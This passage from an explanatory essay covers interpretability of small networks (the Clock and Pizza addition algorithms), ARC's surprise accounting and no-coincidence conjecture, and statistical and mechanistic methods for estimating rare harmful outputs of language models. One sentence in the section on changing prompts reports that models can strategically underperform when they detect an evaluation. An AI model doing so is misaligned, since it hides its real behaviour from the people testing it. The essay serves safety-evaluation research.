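Many of the networks arranged the numbers around circles in activation space. Some then used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the result. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. If the numbers a and b have angles wa and wb, the midpoint is

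cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor gives a line through the centre that depends only on the sum, so the network can compute the answer from the line the midpoint lies on. The first factor gives the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between the numbers. If the numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is at the centre and lies on every such line. On an ordinary clock, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza algorithm therefore fails on such pairs, while the Clock algorithm does not.

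This weakness is hard to see in the complete networks because they use several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. To expose it, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time. A Pizza network was right on 32.8% of additions with one circle and 91.4% with three. The 32.8% is another average that obscures a pattern, which the researchers could see only in the results for each pair of inputs. Accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, whereas in a Clock network it did not depend on the difference.

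Several other measurements supported the same conclusion. With one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the first network's output scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Pizza algorithm averages its two inputs, so a small change to either should affect the output in the same way. The cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.99 in the first network and 0.33 in the Clock network. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might have been satisfied with 75%, which is one reason to compare an explanation with a specific alternative.

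The first network contained three more circles that were clearly visible in its embeddings but had little effect on its answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect these were left over from an earlier stage of training. Someone who looked only at the embeddings would probably have included them in the mechanism.

The algorithm a network learned depended on its design, and small changes to the settings or starting weights could change the outcome, so averages over training runs can mislead. The Clock algorithm uses attention to multiply its inputs, whereas the Pizza network had constant attention. Suppose a researcher has ten trained networks, five of each kind, and makes attention constant in all of them. If the Clock networks can no longer do modular addition and the Pizza networks are unchanged, average accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. She might conclude that attention accounts for half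 of a network's accuracy, which is not true of any of the ten.

### Explanations at different levels

The Clock and Pizza algorithms may still have something in common. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. Each group of units in the networks favours a set of possible answers, and combining the groups singles out the right one.

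Both descriptions can be true, just as an engineer can accurately describe both a program and the chip that runs it. The abstract description explains why either kind of network benefits from several circles. The more detailed one explains why a Pizza network with one circle fails when the numbers are opposite each other.

This defence covers only compatible explanations. The two readings of the XOR circuit were at the same level and predicted different outputs for the same intervention, so they could not both be true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction. Researchers can choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors, but once they have fixed all three, how well an explanation does is objective. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report that uncertainty and not just the explanation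 they found first.

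## Measuring how much of a pattern remains to be explained

When several explanations fit the same network, researchers need a way to compare them and to decide when to stop looking. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed measuring both the explanation and whatever it fails to explain in bits.

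An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one toss of heads with a fair coin carries one bit and ten in a row carry ten. Surprise accounting adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation, which is roughly the number of yes/no facts that have to hold for it to work, to the surprise that remains in the pattern given that explanation. A lower total is better. An explanation that restates the data gains nothing, because it moves all the surprise from the second amount to the first.

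ARC designed the method for what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume that the parts of a system are unrelated until someone points out a relation. A proof about a network would have to bound the effect of every interaction between its parts, including incidental ones, and ARC thinks this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess, which may prove wrong if someone finds more structure in the network.

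### A circuit that always outputs true

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit passes the same eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. The gates look haphazard, but the circuit outputs true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. An explanation can start with the fact that the final gate is an OR gate, which outputs true if at least one of its inputs is true. Specifying this takes one bit if AND and OR are equally likely. An OR gate with random inputs outputs true three-quarters of the time, so each output now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, of surprise.

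The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits, one per pair. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance that the final gate outputs true from 75% to 78.1%.

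Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This adds seven bits. This pattern and the pattern of NOT gates together make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always true.

| Facts in the explanation | Bits to state them | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
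| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the swapped AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates saves less than a tenth of a bit by itself. A search that kept only facts with a clear immediate benefit would probably have dropped it and missed the full explanation.

To judge whether an explanation with a lower total might exist, ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the pattern. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form and joined the halves with an OR gate. A random circuit of this shape would satisfy all 23 stated facts about once in 2²³ (8.4 million) tries, which amounts to 23 bits of selection. The explanation's total is also 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

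### The difference from minimum description length

Surprise accounting resembles minimum description length, the principle of choosing the statistical model that minimises the bits needed to state the model plus the bits needed to state the data given the model. ARC notes that surprise accounting also resembles the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each free parameter.

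Minimum description length and surprise accounting apply to different things. Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length would select a model that ignores the inputs and always outputs true. This model takes very few bits and describes the data perfectly, but it doesn't explain why a circuit with these particular gates behaves that way. In surprise accounting, we take the circuit as given and look for facts about its parts that make the outputs unsurprising.

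Sometimes the best explanation is a lookup table. If a network has memorised 1,000 unrelated birthdays, each carries log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, so a table of them takes about 8,500 bits. ARC accepts such a table as a good enough explanation if no other explanation takes fewer bits in total. For the networks that learned addition with 59 numbers, a table of all 3,481 sums would take about 20,000 bits, and an explanation based on the Clock or Pizza algorithm should take far fewer.

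### Two patterns in bits

Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests overall but refuses 100 consecutive requests about picking locks. If each refusal were an independent event with a probability of 10%, describing the run would take 100 × log₂ 10, or about 332 bits. Given a rule that the model refuses 99% of requests on this topic, describing the run takes only 100 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 1.5 bits. Stating the rule takes about 10 bits to pick the topic out of 1,000 and 7 bits to give the rate to the nearest percentage point, so the total falls from 332 bits to about 18.

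The error cluster in tenancy law, by contrast, leaves nothing to explain. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of at least 12 errors in 100 questions was 0.43%, which corresponds to about 8 bits of surprise. Picking tenancy law out of 1,000 topics takes about 10 bits, more than the surprise an explanation could remove. The developer could still find that tenancy law is difficult after collecting more questions. Subtracting log₂ 1,000 bits for the choice of topic is equivalent to the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by 1,000.

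The rule about locks removes the surprise about the outputs but raises the new question of why this network refuses one topic and answers others, which a network with random weights would almost certainly not do. The rule is a statistical description, much like the model that always outputs true, and includes nothing about the inside of the network. The kind of explanation ARC wants would begin with facts about the weights, perhaps that they give requests about locks unusually high scores along a refusal direction, and derive the refusals from them. Such an explanation would probably take more than 18 bits, but it would also explain why the network behaves this way.

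### Counting bits in trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) applies surprise accounting to small trained networks. One network, with ten weights, identifies the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

The network's preference between the two answers is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive, and their values depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. Establishing this took 14 bits, because the researchers checked the signs of all ten weights and whether four of them exceeded 1 in size. In four regions, the network answers correctly as long as a particular coefficient is the larger one, and checking this took one bit per region. In the other two, the coefficients have to be nearly equal. They matched to within one part in 2¹¹, which required 11 bits per region to establish. The total is 40 bits, and the error rate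 predicted from the explanation is almost exactly the measured one.

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that selected its weights. For this network, ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. The same region-by-region check would not count as understanding a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the explanation would soon need more bits than the weights contain.

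ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights, but not one with 432 weights that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Its researchers worked out that five of the larger network's 16 hidden units roughly keep track of the largest number so far, in some cases with one number left out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that was 99% accurate. But they couldn't derive the trained network's accuracy from what they had found, even though that network is millions of times smaller than a language model.

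### Whether coincidences have reasons

A researcher who keeps looking because a pattern still carries 300 bits of surprise is assuming that there is something to find. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) defends a similar assumption about mathematics. For example, mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in the long run in the decimal expansion of π, although nobody has proved it. Nobody has seen a clear bias in 62.8 trillion digits. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would produce a clear bias within the first million digits.

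If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, the excess would amount to nearly 800 bits of surprise, and choosing 3 from the ten digits would account for only about three of those bits. Under Gowers's no-coincidence principle, such an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason.

A pattern may have a reason and still be only approximate. The number e^(π√163) is less than a trillionth below a whole number, and someone who had calculated only twelve decimal places might conclude that it is a whole number. Gowers explains that it equals a series whose first two terms are whole numbers and whose other terms are tiny, so it differs from a whole number only by the sum of those tiny terms.

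A reason may also be statistical. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. We can predict roughly how many such sums each even number has by treating the primes as random numbers, subject to a few constraints about small divisors. Even multiples of 3, for instance, should have about twice as many as other even numbers. Gowers reports that these predictions are remarkably accurate, and he finds them much more convincing than a long list of even numbers that satisfy the conjecture.

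He restricts the principle to sufficiently natural statements. Anyone who tries enough contrived formulas will find one that comes very close to a whole number by chance, just as a developer who checks 1,000 topics will find error clusters. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, similarly requires a coincidence to be more striking than the selection involved in finding it would explain.

Not everyone accepts the principle. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, calls it a basic belief that most mathematicians take for granted although it is "unproved and unprovable". *Extraordinary Types* (2020) describes a more general view that we cannot judge in advance whether a fact is likely to have an explanation, and have to find out empirically which facts do and which are brute. The XOR and AlgZoo networks show that some small networks have explanations, but are weak evidence about large ones.

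### A version for circuits

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) replaces the informal principle with a mathematical conjecture about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of violating P, so the chance of no violations would be about e^(−2ⁿ). With n = 10, about a million inputs would each have a 1 in 1,024 chance, so we would expect about a thousand violations.

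With n = 30, finding no violations carries about 1.5 billion bits of surprise, while specifying any circuit of the kind ARC suggests takes fewer than a million bits. Hilton explains that ARC deliberately chose a property so unlikely that no circuit should have it by chance. Some circuits do have it, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

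The conjecture is that a fast verification algorithm exists that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and either accepts or rejects them. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and the same limit applies to the length of the advice. The algorithm has to meet two conditions:

1. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the algorithm accept.
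2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, but it need not be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no discernible pattern. Only 2ⁿ distinct cases then matter, and the chance that none of them violates P is about 37%. Some such circuits will have P without any further structure, so the algorithm has to accept advice that only identifies the unchanged bits. It will then also accept some circuits that lack P.

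ARC first considered circuits that output 1 for every input. That version was too easy, because an algorithm could try a few random inputs and would need no advice. Random sampling doesn't help with P, because even an ordinary circuit violates P for only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs.

The conjecture is related to a major open question in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a fast algorithm can confirm every "yes" using a short certificate, and coNP is the class for which the same holds for every "no". A single input can show that a circuit violates P, but nobody knows a short certificate that would work for every circuit that satisfies it. ARC points out that the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if the verification algorithm had to reject every circuit without the property. Most complexity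 theorists think NP = coNP is false. The conjecture is much weaker than that because it allows mistakes on a small share of random circuits. ARC believes it, but expects that nobody could prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics.

The conjecture matters for networks because a trained network's loss is too far below a random network's to be a coincidence. ARC expects the structure of the weights to explain the low loss, and says it might change its research direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true, but they write that if it were false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models.

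Even if the conjecture is true and short advice exists for every surprising circuit, there may be no practical way to find it. ARC also doesn't require that people can understand its explanations. It wants to use them in calculations, such as estimates of how likely a rare failure is.

### The choice of baseline

Every count of bits depends on what we would have expected without the explanation. In the first circuit, the OR gate counted as one bit only because we assumed that AND and OR were equally likely. The figure of 332 bits for the refusals about locks similarly depends on the assumption that requests on the same topic are independent.

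Suppose instead that each topic has its own refusal probability, shared by all requests on that topic and drawn from the Beta(1,9) distribution in the earlier example. The average is still 10%, but the chance of 100 refusals in a row is now 1 in 4 trillion, which is about 42 bits of surprise rather than 332. Subtracting 10 bits for the choice of topic leaves 32, which is still enough to require an explanation. If the 100 requests were slight rewordings of one request, the run might be little more surprising than a single refusal.

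A bad baseline can also make a pattern with no special cause look extraordinary. If the developer had expected the 139 prompts with five refusals in ten to stay at 50% on the second run, their fall to 30% would amount to more than 120 bits of surprise. Allowing for regression to the mean removes nearly all of that surprise without referring to anything inside the network. A large number of bits therefore shows that the baseline is missing something, which need not be a mechanism.

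Random networks are not a neutral baseline either. Dunbar and Aaronson analysed very wide networks with random weights and found that whether their outputs for different inputs are nearly independent depends on the activation function, the simple formula that each unit applies to its input. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the outputs become more and more alike as the network gets deeper, while with tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero, they become nearly independent. Almost identical outputs for 100 different inputs would therefore be expected from a deep ReLU network with random weights, but would be a coincidence in a deep tanh network with random weights.

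Dunbar and Aaronson therefore propose a version of the conjecture for tanh networks, where the property is that no input made up of n values of 1 or −1 makes all n outputs negative. As stated, the property doesn't seem rare enough. There are 2ⁿ inputs, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making every output negative, so about 37% of random networks should have the property. The algorithm could not accept all of these and still reject 99% of random networks. Checking only half of the outputs would make the property rare.

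### Structure without a short explanation

A second objection is that trained weights may contain structure that no short explanation captures. If a model's refusals about locks depended on 5,000 unrelated memorised associations, the best explanation might be a list of all 5,000. Surprise accounting accepts such a lookup table when nothing shorter works, but a developer would learn little from it.

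A very short explanation can be equally unhelpful. An ARC researcher gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed together determine all of its weights. This recipe is a very short explanation, in bits, of everything the network does, but using it means repeating the whole training run. For a language model, the recipe would also have to include the training data. The researcher suggests a better explanation might be a series of programs in which longer ones run faster.

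A network may also have a short explanation that nobody can recover once training is finished. Most cryptographers believe one can rewrite a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a network's structure were hidden this well in its weights, inspecting them would not reveal it. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it appears.

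This part of the work is at an early stage. The same researcher writes that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of how to identify structure and use it in an estimate, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if ARC kept failing to find one.

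## Rare events, new conditions and repairs: where a measured rate falls short

People argue that a measured rate is not enough for dealing with rare failures, predicting what a network will do under new conditions or repairing its faults, and that developers need to understand the mechanism. ARC hopes to calculate the probability of rare failures from its explanations. The arguments for understanding the mechanism need checking, because statistical methods have improved, and an account of a network's internals may fail in the same situations as a measured rate.

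### What a clean test shows

Suppose the developer runs a model on 3,000 independent prompts and gets no harmful responses. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. After n prompts with no harmful responses, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million prompts. She can't give a lower bound above zero until a harmful response appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when such responses are rare, getting one can also take a very large number of samples.

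Even a bound of one in a million may be too weak for a widely used model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that, on one prompt in a hundred million, is likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts after release would contain about a hundred.

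Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful responses should change a developer's estimate of the harm rate. Suppose the rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and the developer considers the two equally likely. After 520 prompts with no harmful response, the number in a public test called AdvBench, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%. A clean result on a test of this size is therefore good evidence about common failures but provides almost no evidence about rare ones.

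Making a test better at distinguishing safe models from unsafe ones helps more than making it longer. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a model with a certain fault and 10% of the time against one without it, a single failed attack provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts do when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both provides no evidence about whether a model has the fault. But the developer has to know both success rates, so she needs some models that she already knows have the fault and others that she knows lack it.

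### Forecasting the worst prompts

A model that has refused a prompt ten times may still have a small chance of giving a harmful response to it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. It uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

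Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory shows that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow one of three types of distribution, and they assume the Gumbel type. In its upper tail, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. This makes the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability a power law in the number of prompts, the same form as the curve for repeated attempts at a set of problems.

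Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, which is two-thirds of its previous value. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. The developer has predicted a failure that a test of 1,000 prompts with one response each would probably have missed.

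Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 prompts. They mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the network's token probabilities without sampling. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

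The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated the behaviour being measured. The average error in that experiment was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

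These experiments extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts always came from the same source as the larger set. Even then, the forecast can fail if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in an unusual format that produces a harmful response half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of these, but a set of 100,000 would contain about ten. The worst prompt in the larger set would then have at least a 50% chance of producing a harmful response, while the forecast might still be 1.7%.

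Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on prompts that users had sent to chatbots and that had been labelled toxic. They measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They point out that no forecast based on common prompts can be reliable if a model's scores on those prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

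### Using the inside of the network to estimate a rate

A developer can use a network's internals to estimate a rare probability without explaining it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model's activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often. It then corrects for the steering by importance sampling, which weights each response by how much more or less probable it was in the original model:

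P(harm) = average of [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y),

where y is a response from the steered model, p and q are its probabilities in the original and steered models, and h(y) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of the steered model's responses to a prompt are harmful, and each of these is 100,000 times less probable in the original model. The original model's harm rate is then one in a million. A thousand steered responses would estimate it to within about 10%, whereas the developer would expect to wait a million ordinary responses for the first harmful one.

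In practice the weights vary, which makes the estimate less precise. But the method works even if the steering direction isn't what normally causes harmful responses, because the weights correct for any change steering makes. This avoids the main problem with using steering as an explanation. The steered model must still be able to produce every kind of harmful response that the original can, or the estimate will usually be too low. The method also covers only one prompt at a time, so the developer has to know which prompts to try.

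Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from activations for estimating how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They tested three small trained transformers, with one, two and four layers. They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion runs and found them to be between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

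Importance sampling searches for inputs that favour the target token. The best-developed alternative, an extrapolation method, splits each activation into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Both methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation. Unlike extrapolation, however, importance sampling depends on finding an input that produces the behaviour.

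Extrapolation depends instead on its assumption of independence. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the artificial samples tended to overestimate rare events. They replaced the samples with a method that moves activations towards the failure in stages. An event with a probability of one in a million might be split into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. This reduced the bias, but the older method could do better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, and a developer who fears missing a catastrophe might reasonably prefer an estimator that is usually too high.

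### The matching sampling principle

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since made outperforming random sampling its main goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple reason to think this is possible. Suppose a response is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while waiting to observe a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if they were wrong about the structure and the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher than their estimate.

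The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that this kind of reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling. Averaging N random outputs of a network gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of one output divided by N. According to the principle, every network design has an estimation algorithm that, for any setting of the weights, can match this accuracy in about the time of N runs, given the right explanation, which is at most about as long as the list of weights.

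The algorithm must also be mechanistic. ARC has no formal definition of this word, but uses it to mean roughly that the algorithm deduces the answer from the network's structure. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 100 random inputs. Someone who relies on sampling would infer that the circuit outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. A mechanistic algorithm would draw no conclusion about the other inputs until it had an explanation for why they should be expected to give the same output.

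As stated so far, the principle allows an explanation that simply contains the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, and choosing its value at random after fixing the explanation. The algorithm then has to estimate the average output for that context. With many possible contexts, the explanation is too short to list all the answers.

The principle allows some results to be coincidences. In another of ARC's examples, a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple estimate gives 50%. Only the first ten bits affect the output. They have 1,024 combinations, and if each had an even chance of producing a 1, the share would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so a one-point gap could easily arise by chance. The mechanistic part of the explanation is that the other 90 bits have no effect. The explanation does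 not account for the gap, and the algorithm finds the 49% by checking the combinations.

ARC expects an algorithm that matches sampling even on unstructured networks to do much better on trained ones, which have more structure to use. So far, ARC has shown an advantage over sampling mainly on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. One of these networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and about 330,000 weights.

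The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs, here a normal distribution, and calculates the approximate distribution of the activations at each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. It tracks the means and the correlations between units, and more accurate versions also track some of the ways the activations depart from a normal distribution. With four hidden layers, it needed in some cases less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy.

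The advantage was greater for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. With that much computation, sampling would usually return an estimate of zero. With eight hidden layers, however, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center also reports in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that its algorithms often take longer than sampling in practice, because it has not optimised them for real hardware.

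ARC compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts with random weights. Training can make certain complicated correlations important, and the algorithm does not identify which ones to track. In 2025, ARC also reported progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. ARC says it still needs, among other things, a way to handle real-world inputs, because nobody can write a formula for the distribution of requests that users send to ChatGPT.

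Plain sampling is therefore not enough for very rare failures, but a developer does not necessarily need a mechanism. The methods available today for a large trained language model are statistical forecasts and sampling from a steered version of the model. Both can miss a kind of prompt that nobody thought to test. A mechanistic estimate is attractive because in principle it would not miss such prompts.

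### When the prompts change

The bound of 0.1% applies to prompts from the same source as the 3,000 in the test. If only the mix of categories changes, the developer can reweight the category rates, as in the example where the share of harmful requests doubled. Reweighting fails if the rates within the categories change, perhaps because users discover a wording that makes the model comply with harmful requests. More trials with the old wordings would not reveal that change.

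Being tested can also change how a model behaves. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform when they detect an evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, running more trials mostly gives a more precise measurement of its behaviour in tests.

Knowing a mechanism ought to help here, because a mechanism might show which features of a prompt matter. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that this depends on what researchers have actually established about it. They use a hierarchy of questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusals, the levels are as follows:

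1. Association: do certain activations predict whether the model refuses?
2. Intervention: does changing those activations change how often it refuses?
3. Counterfactual: for a particular prompt that got past the model, what change to the activations would have made it refuse?

The change in a model's overall refusal rate may not show how steering affects a given prompt. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful prompts without steering and 60 with it. Steering may have added ten refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have produced 50 new refusals while making the model answer 40 prompts that it used to refuse. The two rates are the same in both cases.

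Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims very hard to verify. When the change is precisely specified, claims about networks seem easier to verify than claims about patients, because a developer can rerun the same prompt with the same seed after making the change. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder. For example, if a second attention head would take over when the developer removes the first, she has to decide whether to let it.

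Even a correct answer about one prompt does not show what would happen with others. Joshi and colleagues point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no analysis of it can separate them. Similarly, suppose all the harmful requests in a study of refusals are blunt and all the harmless ones are polite. A researcher might find a direction that separates them perfectly and controls refusals, and call it harmfulness when it actually represents bluntness. Polite harmful requests would then get through. To tell which it represents, she needs requests in which harmfulness and tone vary independently.

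Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This result depends partly on how they interpreted ordinary verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence about how the papers word their claims than about whether their findings are wrong.

Findings about a model's internals have not clearly carried over to new conditions better than measured rates have. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to models that stopped working when someone reworded the prompt, steering directions that became unreliable on unfamiliar data, probes that failed when the data changed, and a circuit that accounted for a behaviour on the test prompts but was brittle on others. They attribute such failures to evidence that never singled out the right explanation. That is plausible, but anyone could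 say after any failure that the researchers had not found the true mechanism, so the claim is more useful when researchers say in advance which assumption the result depends on and then test it.

Some mechanisms can be used to predict what happens in new cases. From the formula for the Pizza algorithm, researchers could tell which pairs of numbers a network with one circle would get wrong. A statistical explanation can carry over too. McCoy and colleagues had predicted an effect of output probability, and it persisted, though more weakly, in a model trained to reason. Both explanations identified what the errors depend on.

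### Repairs without a mechanism

Developers can often lower a failure rate without knowing what inside the model causes the failures. Targeted training data reduced errors in mathematics, a new prompt reduced errors in sorting words, and a consistency check reduced false answers. In each case, the failures were common enough for researchers to measure the improvement.

Detecting the effect of a repair gets harder as failures become rarer. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a failure rate of 1%, the developer needs about 4,700 trials before the repair and 4,700 after it. For a rate of one in a million, she needs about 47 million before and after. Waiting for a run of trials without a failure would not solve the problem. By Kaur's formula, 458 such trials in a row multiply the odds of a 0.5% rate against a 1% rate by ten. But a model with a 0.5% rate has only a 10%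 chance of completing 458 trials without a failure, so even a repair that halved the rate would usually fail this test.

A rare failure may also never occur during ordinary training. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers it, there is a 90% chance that none of ten million training prompts will. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause the failure and train the model on them. Wu and Hilton note that training against one search method generally gives weak protection against others.

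Schwarzer and Niekum show that developers can still reduce some rare risks using only a model's outputs. They set up a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, and scored each prompt by how close the model came to revealing it. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small set and a large one, forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and trained the model to make the forecast more accurate. To stop the model from becoming riskier, they let each prompt affect the training only when the change would lower that prompt's score.

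On new prompts, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against the risk did, while changing the model's responses to ordinary prompts far less. The researchers didn't need to know which part of the network revealed the password, but they did need a score that shows how close a model is to failing, and training prompts that include the rare kinds.

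Changing a model's internals is not necessarily more reliable. Amplifying the components that favour abstention, for instance, also made the model abstain needlessly more often. Joshi and colleagues describe edits that worked only for the original wording. A developer who repairs a component therefore has to test new wordings and look for side effects, as she would after changing the training data.

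Understanding a mechanism would be more valuable for failures that a developer cannot find in advance and cannot wait to observe. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues propose training a network to reduce a mechanistic estimate of its loss, which could include the risk of an event that never occurs in training. They tested this on a very small scale by training a network with layers of 8 units to imitate a random network with layers of 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

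### The dispute over strategy

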